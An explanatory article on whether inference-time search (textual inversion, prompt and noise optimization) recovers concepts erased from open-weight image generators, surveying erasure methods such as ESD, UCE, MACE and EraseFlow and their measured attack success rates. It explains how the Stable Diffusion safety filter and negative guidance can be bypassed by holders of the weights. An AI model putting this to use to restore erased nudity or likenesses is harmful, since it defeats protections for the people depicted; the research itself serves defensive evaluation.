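# Does inference-time optimization undo safety tuning and concept erasure in open-weight image generators?

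## How image generators work and what releasing their weights allows

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Its output depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the results. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Stability AI released the best-known early example, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022, and safety researchers still often test its first versions.

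Developers usually worry about these models producing sexual images, imitations of a living artist's style and likenesses of real people. One response is concept erasure, editing a trained model's weights so that it stops generating a chosen concept. This is a form of safety tuning, which covers any further training meant to make a model avoid harmful output. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, presented an early erasure method and wrote that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". About five months later, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested seven methods, including this one, and found inputs that brought erased concepts back without changing the edited weights.

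Inference-time optimization is a search for an input or a sampling path while the weights stay fixed. What it can search over depends on what goes into making a picture.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), a study of training-data filters, describes the model's three parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, a denoising network removes the noise, and an autoencoder translates between images and a compressed form of them.

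The text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding, a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. Stable Diffusion's first versions use the encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions.

The latent is the compressed form of the image. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that published the model, the autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers at each remaining position. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image holds 786,432 numbers, while its latent holds 16,384 (64 × 64 × 4), or one forty-eighth as many. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computation, because training the strongest models directly on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days.

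Training works on captioned images. The encoder turns an image into its latent $z_0$, and the training program mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $t$ counts the noise level, from 0 (clean) to $T$ (almost pure noise), and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a fixed schedule that falls from 1 towards 0 and sets how much of the image survives at level $t$. The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$ with $\theta$ for its weights, receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the text embedding $c$, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average squared error small:

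$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over training images, captions, noise samples and noise levels. The formula has no term for parachutes. The network learns to remove noise from pictures of parachutes because the training data contains such pictures, and there is no entry for "parachute" that a developer could delete.

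The prompt enters the denoising network through cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each position in the partly denoised latent supplies a query (a row of $Q$). Each word of the prompt supplies a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$). The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well every position matches every word, $d$ (the length of a key) keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax function turns them into shares that add up to one. Each position then receives a blend of the words' values, weighted by those shares. Other layers do not take the text as input. Gandikota and colleagues compared two pictures of a similar car made from different prompts. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car", while the self-attention layers, which relate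 parts of the image to one another, contributed in both cases. A developer who edits only the cross-attention weights is therefore changing how the word affects the picture, and may leave many of the weights used to draw the object unchanged.

Most generators then exaggerate the effect of the prompt. The technique is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the program sometimes replaces the caption with an empty one (10% of the time in the later first-generation versions of Stable Diffusion), so that one network can predict noise both with and without a prompt. During generation the network makes both predictions at each step, and the sampling code combines them:

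$$\tilde\epsilon_t = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $s=1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that when $s$ is above 1, each step also moves away from what the network would have produced without a prompt. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen also used this method.

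Generation starts from a latent of pure random noise, $z_T$, the starting noise or seed latent. A sampler, the rule for getting from one noise level to the next, does the rest. The one that matters most here is the denoising diffusion implicit model, or DDIM, which Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, devised to speed up generation. In the notation of Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, with the guided prediction put in, one step is

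$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\tilde\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\tilde\epsilon_t$$

The first equation subtracts the predicted noise to get $\hat z_0$, an estimate of the finished latent. The second adds back most of that noise, at the slightly lower level $t-1$. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns $z_0$ into pixels.

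The general version of the step includes a term that adds fresh random noise, which DDIM sets to zero. Each step is then deterministic, so the starting noise alone determines the picture for a given model, prompt and guidance scale. Someone trying to recover an erased concept can therefore adjust the 16,384 numbers in the starting noise as well as the prompt. Song and colleagues also showed that the same trained network works with many samplers without retraining.

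Newer generators have different internal designs. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev NVFP4* page describes FLUX.2 [dev] as a "32 billion parameter rectified flow transformer". Its network type and noise schedule differ from Stable Diffusion's, but the person running it still supplies a text embedding, a random seed, a number of steps and a guidance scale.

### What a holder of the weights controls

A customer of a hosted service types a prompt and receives a picture, but someone who has downloaded the model can set every quantity in the equations above.

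| | Customer of a hosted service | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | free choice | free choice |
| Text embedding | always the encoder's output | any list of numbers of the right size |
| Starting noise | normally random | free choice |
| Sampler and guidance | the provider's choice | free choice |
| Weights | out of reach, unless the provider sells fine-tuning | free choice |

This difference determines which safety measures still work after the weights are released. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) reports that prompt classifiers and image checkers are the most common defences in use. Both are separate from the generator. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the public code how the first Stable Diffusion filter operates. After the model generates an image, CLIP converts it into an embedding, and the filter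 measures the similarity between that embedding and 17 stored ones, each representing a sensitive concept. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image.

The safety filter runs after the denoising network has finished. In CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* repository, the filter has its own folder and weights file, and the generator runs equally well without them. Gandikota and colleagues noted that the filter is easy to disable because the code and model weights are public. A user could not disable the same filter if it ran on a company's server.

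Negative guidance is closer to the generator and has the same weakness. A user or provider can replace the empty prompt's embedding in the guidance formula with the embedding of an unwanted concept, so that each step moves the image away from that concept. Safe Latent Diffusion, a more elaborate method, adds a similar correction for unsafe content in general. But the guidance formula is part of the sampling program, not the weights. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, lists Safe Latent Diffusion as a separate pipeline, meaning a script that calls the network step by step. Anyone who calls the network from an ordinary script gets no correction.

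That leaves the weights, which every copy of the model must include. A developer can retrain the model on data that lacks the concept, but training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered for explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. Editing finished weights takes far less computing. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 small training updates. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) also justifies erasure on the grounds that retraining takes too many resources and filters leave the model's internal knowledge unchanged. Commercial developers also treat the published weights as something to protect in their own right. On its page for *FLUX.2 dev*, Black Forest Labs reports having reduced risks in both its "model checkpoints and hosted services", where a checkpoint is a saved file of weights.

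### Searching and fine-tuning

Weights that travel with the model are also weights that the recipient can change. Fine-tuning is further training that does so, whether it updates the whole network or only a small add-on of the type known as LoRA. Inference-time optimization leaves them alone. The two can look very similar on paper, and textual inversion shows how close they are. This technique takes a few example pictures, say of parachutes, and looks for the embedding $v_*$ of an invented word that makes the model reproduce their content:

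$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(v))\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $c(v)$ is the text embedding of a prompt containing the invented word. The squared error is the same one that training and fine-tuning reduce by adjusting the weights $\theta$. Textual inversion freezes $\theta$ and adjusts only $v$, so the search can change only the numbers that represent one word, and the rest of the information needed to draw a parachute must come from the network.

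Pham and colleagues relied on this difference. They called fine-tuning the "trivial approach" to undoing an erasure and did not allow their hypothetical attacker to use it, because once a model has been trained on new images of parachutes, its outputs are little evidence of whether it had retained the concept after the erasure.

Asking whether inference-time optimization undoes erasure raises three questions. Can someone bring the concept back without changing the weights? If so, does that show that the model had kept the concept? And does either answer matter to someone who could also fine-tune the model?

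Recovering an erased concept from a model does not prove that the model still had the ability to draw it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways an erasure method might work. It might redirect the model's guidance, so that the word no longer leads to the concept but the model can still draw it, or it might make images of the concept less likely whatever the input. A search that recovers the concept may show that the model was only redirected, but a search with enough freedom can also supply the picture itself. Xiang and colleagues found that an unconstrained search over noise could make a randomly initialized network, never trained on any image, reconstruct a picture of the target concept. A recovery is therefore stronger evidence that the ability remained when the search had less freedom to supply the picture.

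The third question depends on how much time and hardware fine-tuning requires. Fine-tuning with LoRA typically takes less than an hour on a small GPU, according to Creţu and colleagues. If that is enough to restore an erased concept, resistance to inputs designed to recover the concept protects an open-weight model only against people who are unwilling to fine-tune it.

### Attack success rate and repeated tries

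Researchers report most of these results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a classifier detects the erased concept in the output. Pham and colleagues generated 500 images per object and counted how often a standard image classifier's top answer was the right object. For the parachute, the model scored 96.2% before erasure. After erasure with Gandikota and colleagues' method, it scored 0.0% on the plain prompt and 94.2% with an embedding found by textual inversion.

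Every such figure should be reported alongside the original model's score. For cassette players, the recovered rate was only 6.2%, but the original model scored just 6.4%, so the attack restored nearly all of the original performance. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In this experiment, an attempt was one image, made after a single search had already found the embedding. When every attempt begins with its own search, reaching the same percentage takes much more work.

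A low rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can try again. If one try succeeds with probability $r$, it fails with probability $1-r$, and $n$ independent tries all fail with probability $(1-r)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

Creţu and colleagues use this formula to define difficulty as the smallest $n$ for which the chance reaches a chosen level. For 95%, $n$ is $\ln(0.05)/\ln(1-r)$, rounded up.

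| Success chance per try | Tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At five seconds an image, 59 tries take about five minutes and 2,995 take a little over four hours, plus the time to pick out the successes. With Unified Concept Editing, one of the seven erasure methods that Pham and colleagues tested, 10.0% of images from the plain prompt still showed a recognizable church. Twenty-nine tries with that prompt would very probably produce at least one such image without any search.

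The formula assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. With a deterministic sampler, the same prompt and starting noise give the same picture, so each try needs new noise. Success rates can also differ between prompts. If one prompt in twenty always works and the others never do, the average is 5%, but repeating one of the failing prompts will never work.

The same arithmetic limits what a perfect score can establish. If the true rate were just under 0.6%, a test of 500 images would still show no parachutes at least one time in twenty, and an attacker would have a 95% chance of getting one in about 500 tries. A developer who wanted the search to take twenty years, a target that Creţu and colleagues mention as an example, would need a rate of about one in 42 million at five seconds an image, which a test on a few hundred images cannot confirm.

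Their full estimate of an attacker's time also includes the time spent adapting the model before the first try. For a hosted model without a fine-tuning service, this time is zero, so security depends on making an attacker need a very large number of tries. They argue that a defence for an open-weight model should aim to make successful adaptation about as much work as training a model from scratch.

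## How a concept is erased from a model's weights

Most erasure methods change part of the denoising network so that the concept's name leads to some other picture. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, wrote down an objective that many of them share. Without the noisy latent and the noise level, which are the same throughout, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_r)\rVert_2^2+\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c_k)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_k)\rVert_2^2$$

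Here $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta$ the edited ones. The text embeddings $c_e$, $c_r$ and $c_k$ represent the concept to erase, its replacement, and something the developer wants to keep. Minimizing the first term makes the edited network's output for "parachute" match the original network's output for the replacement, which may be a related word, a general phrase such as "a photo", or the empty prompt. The second term penalizes changes in the network's output for other text.

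Methods differ in what they replace the concept with, which weights they change and how they find the new values. In nearly all of them, the developer lists the inputs in advance, usually the concept's name and some sentences containing it. The objective directly constrains only the model's responses to those inputs, although changing the weights can also affect its responses to other text embeddings.

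### ESD: predicting noise that leads away from the concept

Gandikota and colleagues called their method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It needs the concept's name and no images. They started from the distribution of pictures that they wanted the edited model to produce:

$$P_\theta(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

$P_{\theta_0}(c\,|\,x)$ is the probability that picture $x$ shows concept $c$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. The more clearly a picture shows a parachute, the more the division lowers its probability. Bayes' rule and a gradient of the logarithm turn this ratio into a difference between noise predictions, which gives the training target:

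$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The bracket is the same difference that classifier-free guidance adds to strengthen a prompt. ESD subtracts it.

At each training step, the program uses the model being edited to produce a partly denoised latent from the prompt "parachute". It runs a frozen copy of the original model on that latent twice, with and without the prompt, and combines the two predictions into a target. It then adjusts the edited model's weights to bring its prediction for "parachute" closer to that target.

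Suppose a noise prediction contained only two numbers. For one noisy latent, the original model predicts (1, 2) without a prompt and (3, 1) with the prompt "parachute", so the prompt changes the prediction by (2, −1).

| Strength $\eta$ | Amount subtracted from (1, 2) | Target for "parachute" | Squared distance from the old prediction (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 5 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | (−1, 3) | 20 |
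| 3 | (6, −3) | (−5, 5) | 80 |

The word would have no effect on the edited model at $\eta=0$, but at $\eta=1$ it has the opposite of its old effect, which guidance magnifies. With a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's combined prediction was (16, −5.5). If the prediction without a prompt is still (1, 2), the edited model's combined prediction is (−14, 9.5), which is equally far from (1, 2) in the opposite direction.

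The formula for $P_\theta(x)$ describes a model that rarely draws parachutes under any prompt, but training enforces the target only for the prompt "parachute". The loss does not prevent another text embedding from producing (3, 1) in the edited model. Whether any embedding does so depends on how much the new weights have changed the rest of the network.

The effect of erasure depends partly on which weights the developer trains. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes all the other layers of the denoising network. When the concept was Van Gogh's style, ESD-x removed it from images whose prompts contained his name and left other artists' styles mostly unchanged. ESD-u also removed traces of it from other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommended ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt contains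 no explicit words.

"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" tested ESD-u on Imagenette's ten easily recognized kinds of object, with 500 images for each. On average, an image classifier recognized the erased object in 12.6% of images, down from 78.2%. Recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. After erasure, recognition of French horns fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, but the classifier still recognized churches in 54.2% of images and parachutes in 23.8%. In some failures, the edit had removed only a distinctive part of the object, such as the crosses on churches or the ribs of parachutes.

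A higher $\eta$ erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to other concepts. When the target was nudity, $\eta=1$ removed 83% of cases and lowered recognition of ordinary objects by 7%, while $\eta=10$ removed 92% of cases and lowered recognition by 34%.

### Replacing the concept with a neighbour

ESD does not specify what the model should draw in place of the erased concept. In the method from *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023), the developer chooses an anchor, a broader or similar concept that replaces the target. The anchor for "Grumpy Cat" is "cat", and the anchor for a painting in the style of Van Gogh is a painting.

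For an object, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing the anchor, generated 1,000 images from them with the original model, and inserted the target's name into the prompts. Training then reduces

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w_t\,\lVert \text{sg}\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_r)\big)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_e)\rVert\,\big]$$

where $w_t$ weights the noise levels, $c_r$ might be "photo of a cat" and $c_e$ "photo of a Grumpy Cat". The marker sg tells the program to treat the anchor prediction as fixed, so that only the response to "Grumpy Cat" moves towards it. An extra term, the ordinary training loss on the anchor images, protects the word "cat". A simpler variant pairs the Grumpy Cat prompts with pictures of random cats and runs ordinary training on them, but it learned more slowly and did more harm to related concepts. The whole procedure takes about five minutes per concept.

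Kumari and colleagues also compared training different sets of weights. When they changed only the text embedding, a small spelling mistake in the prompt was enough to bring the concept back. The erasure withstood such mistakes when they changed the cross-attention weights.

A nearby anchor requires a smaller edit. If "kite" gave (2, 2) in the two-number example, the prediction for "parachute" would have to move a squared distance of 2, compared with 20 for ESD. Bui and colleagues tested how the choice of anchor affects other concepts, using 25 objects in five groups of related objects and generating 500 images of each object. Erasing one object mainly damaged the model's ability to generate closely related ones. Among anchors that erased the concept, a closely related object did the least damage, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer. A synonym did less damage but failed to erase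 the concept. Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches for a suitable anchor during training.

The drawback is that a small edit may also leave intact most of what the network uses to draw the erased object.

### Solving for new cross-attention weights

Fine-tuning reaches its new weights in many small steps. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate theirs in one. Their method, UCE, edits the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn a text embedding into a key and a value. If $W_0$ is the old matrix, UCE looks for the $W$ that minimizes

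$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert_2^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert_2^2$$

$E$ lists the embeddings to erase and $P$ those to preserve. The wanted output $v_i^*$ is the old matrix's output for a replacement, such as "art" for an artist's name. Since $W$ enters only through squared linear expressions, the minimum has an exact formula. Written as a change from the old matrix, it is

$$W-W_0=\Big(\sum_{i\in E}(v_i^*-W_0c_i)\,c_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

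Each erased embedding contributes to the weight update the difference between the developer's desired output and the old one. The inverse matrix reduces the update along directions where the preserved embeddings have large components. The output for any other embedding changes only to the extent that, after this adjustment, the embedding overlaps with the erased ones, so it stays the same if there is no overlap. Layers outside cross-attention keep their old weights.

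The edit takes less than a minute and can cover many concepts at once. In a test on 1,000 artists, the UCE team erased some and preserved the rest. They measured image quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two sets are more alike. The original model scored 14.5 on ordinary captions. Erasing 100 artists raised the score to 15.1, and erasing 500 raised it to 72.4.

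Later closed-form methods refine the same calculation. *Empty SPACE* (2026) makes it iterative and produces sparse matrices, in which many entries are zero. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) derives the edit from the outputs of the cross-attention layers during denoising, because text embeddings alone do not show how the network uses a word. It still specifies the concept to erase with a list of short phrasings.

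Forget-Me-Not also works on cross-attention, but by fine-tuning. According to Pham and colleagues, the training program takes reference images of the concept, measures how strongly each position in the image attends to the concept's words, and adjusts the weights to reduce that attention. *Forget-Me-Not* (2023) calls this attention resteering. Later comparisons found the method weak even without an attack. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across the ten Imagenette objects, it prevented recognition of the erased object in only 42.5% of images on average.

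### Small adapters and selected weights

Editing the word itself may not be enough, because the text encoder mixes information between words. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, replaced the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with the embedding of the marker that ends the text, and the model still drew a puppy. Their method erases a concept in three stages:

1. A closed-form edit changes the keys and values of the surrounding words. In a sentence about an airplane, the other words receive the keys and values that they would have had if the sentence had said "sky".
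2. For each concept, the program generates eight example images and marks where the object is. It then trains a LoRA, a small add-on to the key and value matrices, to reduce attention from those positions to the concept's name.
3. Another closed-form calculation merges the add-ons into one set of weights. Simply averaging them made them interfere with one another.

MACE concentrates the LoRA training on later denoising steps. Early steps determine the layout, such as the outline of a face, and later steps determine whose face it is. Changing the early steps to erase one celebrity can therefore damage others who share the name. With this design, MACE erased up to 100 concepts from a single model.

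Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, use a much smaller add-on, which they call a semi-permeable membrane, or SPM. For a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, the output becomes

$$y=Wx+(v_{\text{reg}}^{\top}x)\,v_{\text{sig}}$$

The vector $v_{\text{reg}}$ measures how much of the concept is present in the input, and the layer adds the correction $v_{\text{sig}}$ in proportion to that amount. Training uses a loss like ESD's, with a replacement concept in place of the empty prompt. A second loss keeps the model's original predictions for sampled text embeddings that are far from the concept. The method needs no training images, and a developer can move a trained SPM to another model derived from Stable Diffusion.

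This portability becomes a weakness if a developer publishes the SPM as a separate file, since the recipient can leave it out. The developer could instead merge the SPM into the weights, because the right side of the equation equals $(W+v_{\text{sig}}v_{\text{reg}}^{\top})\,x$, and publish the sum as the new matrix. But Lyu and colleagues also scale the correction by how closely each prompt matches the concept. A fixed matrix cannot reproduce that scaling, and anyone who runs the model with other code can omit it.

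SalUn erases a concept by retraining only half of the model's existing weights. It measures how strongly each weight affects the denoising error on images of the concept and selects those above the median. It then retrains them so that the model's prediction for "parachute", for example, matches its prediction for a different class, while ordinary training on other images preserves the rest of what the model can generate. In a smaller model trained on low-resolution photographs, changing a random half of the weights instead sometimes produced pure noise for the erased class and spoiled other classes. On Imagenette, Fan and colleagues reported that SalUn prevented recognition of the erased object in 99.8% of images.

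In their rerun of ESD, the edited model produced recognizable parachutes in 0.2% of images, against 23.8% in the original ESD paper, so such figures depend heavily on the training run. Pham and colleagues also found, with their own parachute test, that a very low score on the plain prompt doesn't predict how the model will respond to a search.

### Lowering the concept's likelihood directly

Gradient ascent dispenses with the replacement. Ordinary training changes the weights to reduce the denoising error on pictures of a parachute, and gradient ascent changes them to increase it. The task-vector method reaches a similar end by a detour. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw more parachutes, which gives weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

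$$\theta=\theta_0-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_0)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. Gradient ascent and task vectors both train on pictures of the concept, so they change more than the link between the word and the picture. They also damage unrelated concepts more than ESD-u and UCE do. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu and colleagues compared methods on ten objects and three art styles. After gradient ascent, a classifier found the erased concept in 0.6% of images from the plain prompt, but recognized only 52.2% of unrelated concepts. The corresponding figures were 2.2% and 60.4% for task vectors, 1.0% and 70.4% for ESD-u, and 4.4% and 75.0% for UCE.

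Kumari and colleagues had already tried a version of gradient ascent that penalized large changes to the weights, and it damaged concepts close to the target. These results explain why most developers of erasure methods chose to replace the target concept with something else. The methods with the best image quality may also remove the least.

### Preference tuning and corrections during sampling

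Safety tuning can also start from comparisons between pictures. Diffusion-DPO adapts direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of answers. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred picture $x^+$ and a rejected picture $x^-$. For safety, the preferred picture might show a clothed person and the rejected one a naked person. Let $D(x)$ be the edited model's denoising error on a picture minus the original model's error on it. In simplified form, the loss is

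$$-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[D(x^+)-D(x^-)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. The loss falls when the model becomes better at denoising the preferred picture relative to the rejected one.

Preference tuning teaches a model to favor one picture over another for a given prompt. One set of comparisons can cover several kinds of harm, but unlike erasure, the method doesn't aim to remove any concept completely. Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025) write in *EraseFlow* that such methods often fail to suppress a concept fully. DUO, which adapts preference tuning to erasure with its own data and regularization, did better. On 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity, a detector found nudity in 93.7% of the original model's images, 16.9% after DUO and 13.3% after ESD.

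Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the weights as they are. At each denoising step, the sampling program makes a third prediction, for a text $c_u$ that describes unsafe content, and subtracts its effect inside the guidance formula:

$$\tilde\epsilon_t=\epsilon(\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)-\mu\odot\big(\epsilon(c_u)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big)\big]$$

The multiplier $\mu$ scales each number separately (denoted by $\odot$) and is zero where the prompt is not leading towards the unsafe content. ESD's target contains a similar subtraction, but ESD makes it during training and stores the result in the weights, while Safe Latent Diffusion repeats it for every image.

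ESD's developers compared it with Safe Latent Diffusion on five modern artists' styles. Thirteen people rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a picture came from the artist. Pictures from the original model averaged 3.21, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion, set to avoid the artist's name, and 1.12 for ESD-x. However, *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) reports that ESD and several sampling-time methods all had difficulty reducing nudity beyond a certain point, and suggests that negative guidance itself may be the cause.

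### Training on whole denoising paths

ESD picks its training steps at random from the whole denoising process. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, restricted training to part of it. Training on only the last 70% of steps erased nearly as well as ordinary ESD and kept the FID about the same, at 15.2 compared with 15.4. Training on only the first 70% badly damaged the images, raising the FID to 69.7, but it also made the model harder to attack. An adversarial prompt search succeeded 57.7% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the model trained on the last 70%.

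EraseFlow trains on complete paths from noise to image. It borrows from generative flow networks, models that learn to produce outcomes in proportion to a reward. In each round, the program generates a path $z^*_T,\dots,z^*_0$ from a safe anchor prompt, such as "fully dressed person". It then trains the model to give that same path the right probability when the prompt names the concept to erase:

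$$\Big(\log Z+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(z^*_{t-1}\,|\,z^*_t,c_e)-\log\beta-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(z^*_t\,|\,z^*_{t-1})\Big)^2$$

The first sum measures how likely the edited model is to take each denoising step when prompted with the erased concept's name. The second measures how likely the program is to reverse those steps when it adds noise. $Z$ is a number learned during training, and $\beta$ here is a fixed reward for every safe path. Because the reward is fixed, the developer doesn't need to train a separate model to judge the images.

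Kusumba and colleagues proved that if this loss reaches zero for every safe path, and if the original model satisfies the matching condition for the safe prompt, the edited model's images for the erased name follow the same distribution as the original model's images for the safe prompt. They conclude that this completely erases the visual concept. However, the equation covers only one text embedding, $c_e$, so it does not determine what the edited model will generate from another embedding. In real training, the loss also only approaches zero.

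EraseFlow improved on ESD and was much faster. It took 2.8 minutes on one high-end GPU, compared with 45 minutes for ESD, though it used 42 gigabytes of memory instead of 12. With EraseFlow, nudity appeared in 2.8% of images generated from the 142 prompts mentioned above. Under an attack that searched for adversarial prompts, it appeared in 33.9%, compared with 78.8% for ESD. AdvUnlearn, which trains against such attacks, reduced this to 16.9% but took 24 hours.

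### Versions for transformer-based generators

Researchers developed most of these methods on early versions of Stable Diffusion. Newer generators such as FLUX use a transformer, and many train it by flow matching. Instead of the noise, the network predicts a velocity $v$, the direction in which the latent should move on its way between noise and image. ESD's subtraction carries over with velocities in place of noise predictions:

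$$v_{\text{target}}=v_{\theta_0}(\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[v_{\theta_0}(c)-v_{\theta_0}(\varnothing)\big]$$

*FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of this loss that also penalizes attention to the concept's words. It also describes differential vector erasure, which needs no training and treats a concept as a direction in the velocity field. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure in these models as a reward optimization problem.

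Methods tied to particular layers need more adaptation. UCE works on any generator with linear cross-attention projections, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), but MACE depends on the noise schedule of a diffusion model and does not suit autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece. *Mosaic* (2026) adapted MACE to a diffusion transformer by applying MACE's merging formula to the transformer's linear weights. It also tested EraseAnything, which supplies a separate LoRA for each concept, by averaging the LoRAs. Closed-form merging and per-concept LoRAs can thus still be used on diffusion transformers, although the weights they change have a different function there.

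### How developers measure success

The usual test begins with plain prompts such as "an image of a parachute". An image classifier counts how many of the resulting images show a parachute, or the NudeNet detector checks them for exposed body parts. The MACE team set three requirements for success: the concept's name should no longer produce it, nor should synonyms, and unrelated prompts should give the same kinds of images as before. To test the third, researchers typically generate thousands of images from everyday captions, compute the FID, and use CLIP to score how well each image matches its caption.

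Results from different papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own settings. In *CoreUnlearn*, Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026) ran several methods under the same conditions on the ten Imagenette objects. They allowed changes only to attention layers and used only the empty prompt to protect other content.

| Method | Images in which the erased object is still recognized | Images in which other objects are recognized |
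|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| ESD | 15.2% | 83.8% |
| CoreUnlearn | 9.4% | 87.8% |
| RECE | 9.1% | 81.0% |
| Ablating Concepts | 7.2% | 82.9% |
| UCE | 1.9% | 76.8% |

RECE extends UCE by repeatedly finding and erasing embeddings that still produce the concept. Zhao and colleagues' CoreUnlearn separates a concept's effect on the prediction into components and changes only the component that responds to the text and stays stable across different noise. The shared conditions may put UCE at a disadvantage, since its formula can take a long list of concepts to preserve and here it received only the empty prompt. ESD, Ablating Concepts and UCE remain common baselines, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* used all three in October 2026.

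An erasure method can also score well on removal when it removes too much. Kusumba and colleagues tested whether models could omit one detail, such as the logo on a Nike shoe or the wings of a Pegasus, and keep everything else. ESD scored 94.0 out of 100 for removing the detail but 59.4 when the score also measured how well it kept the rest of the picture. EraseFlow removed the detail less reliably but scored 76.0 on the combined measure.

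## Experiments that search for a prompt or text embedding

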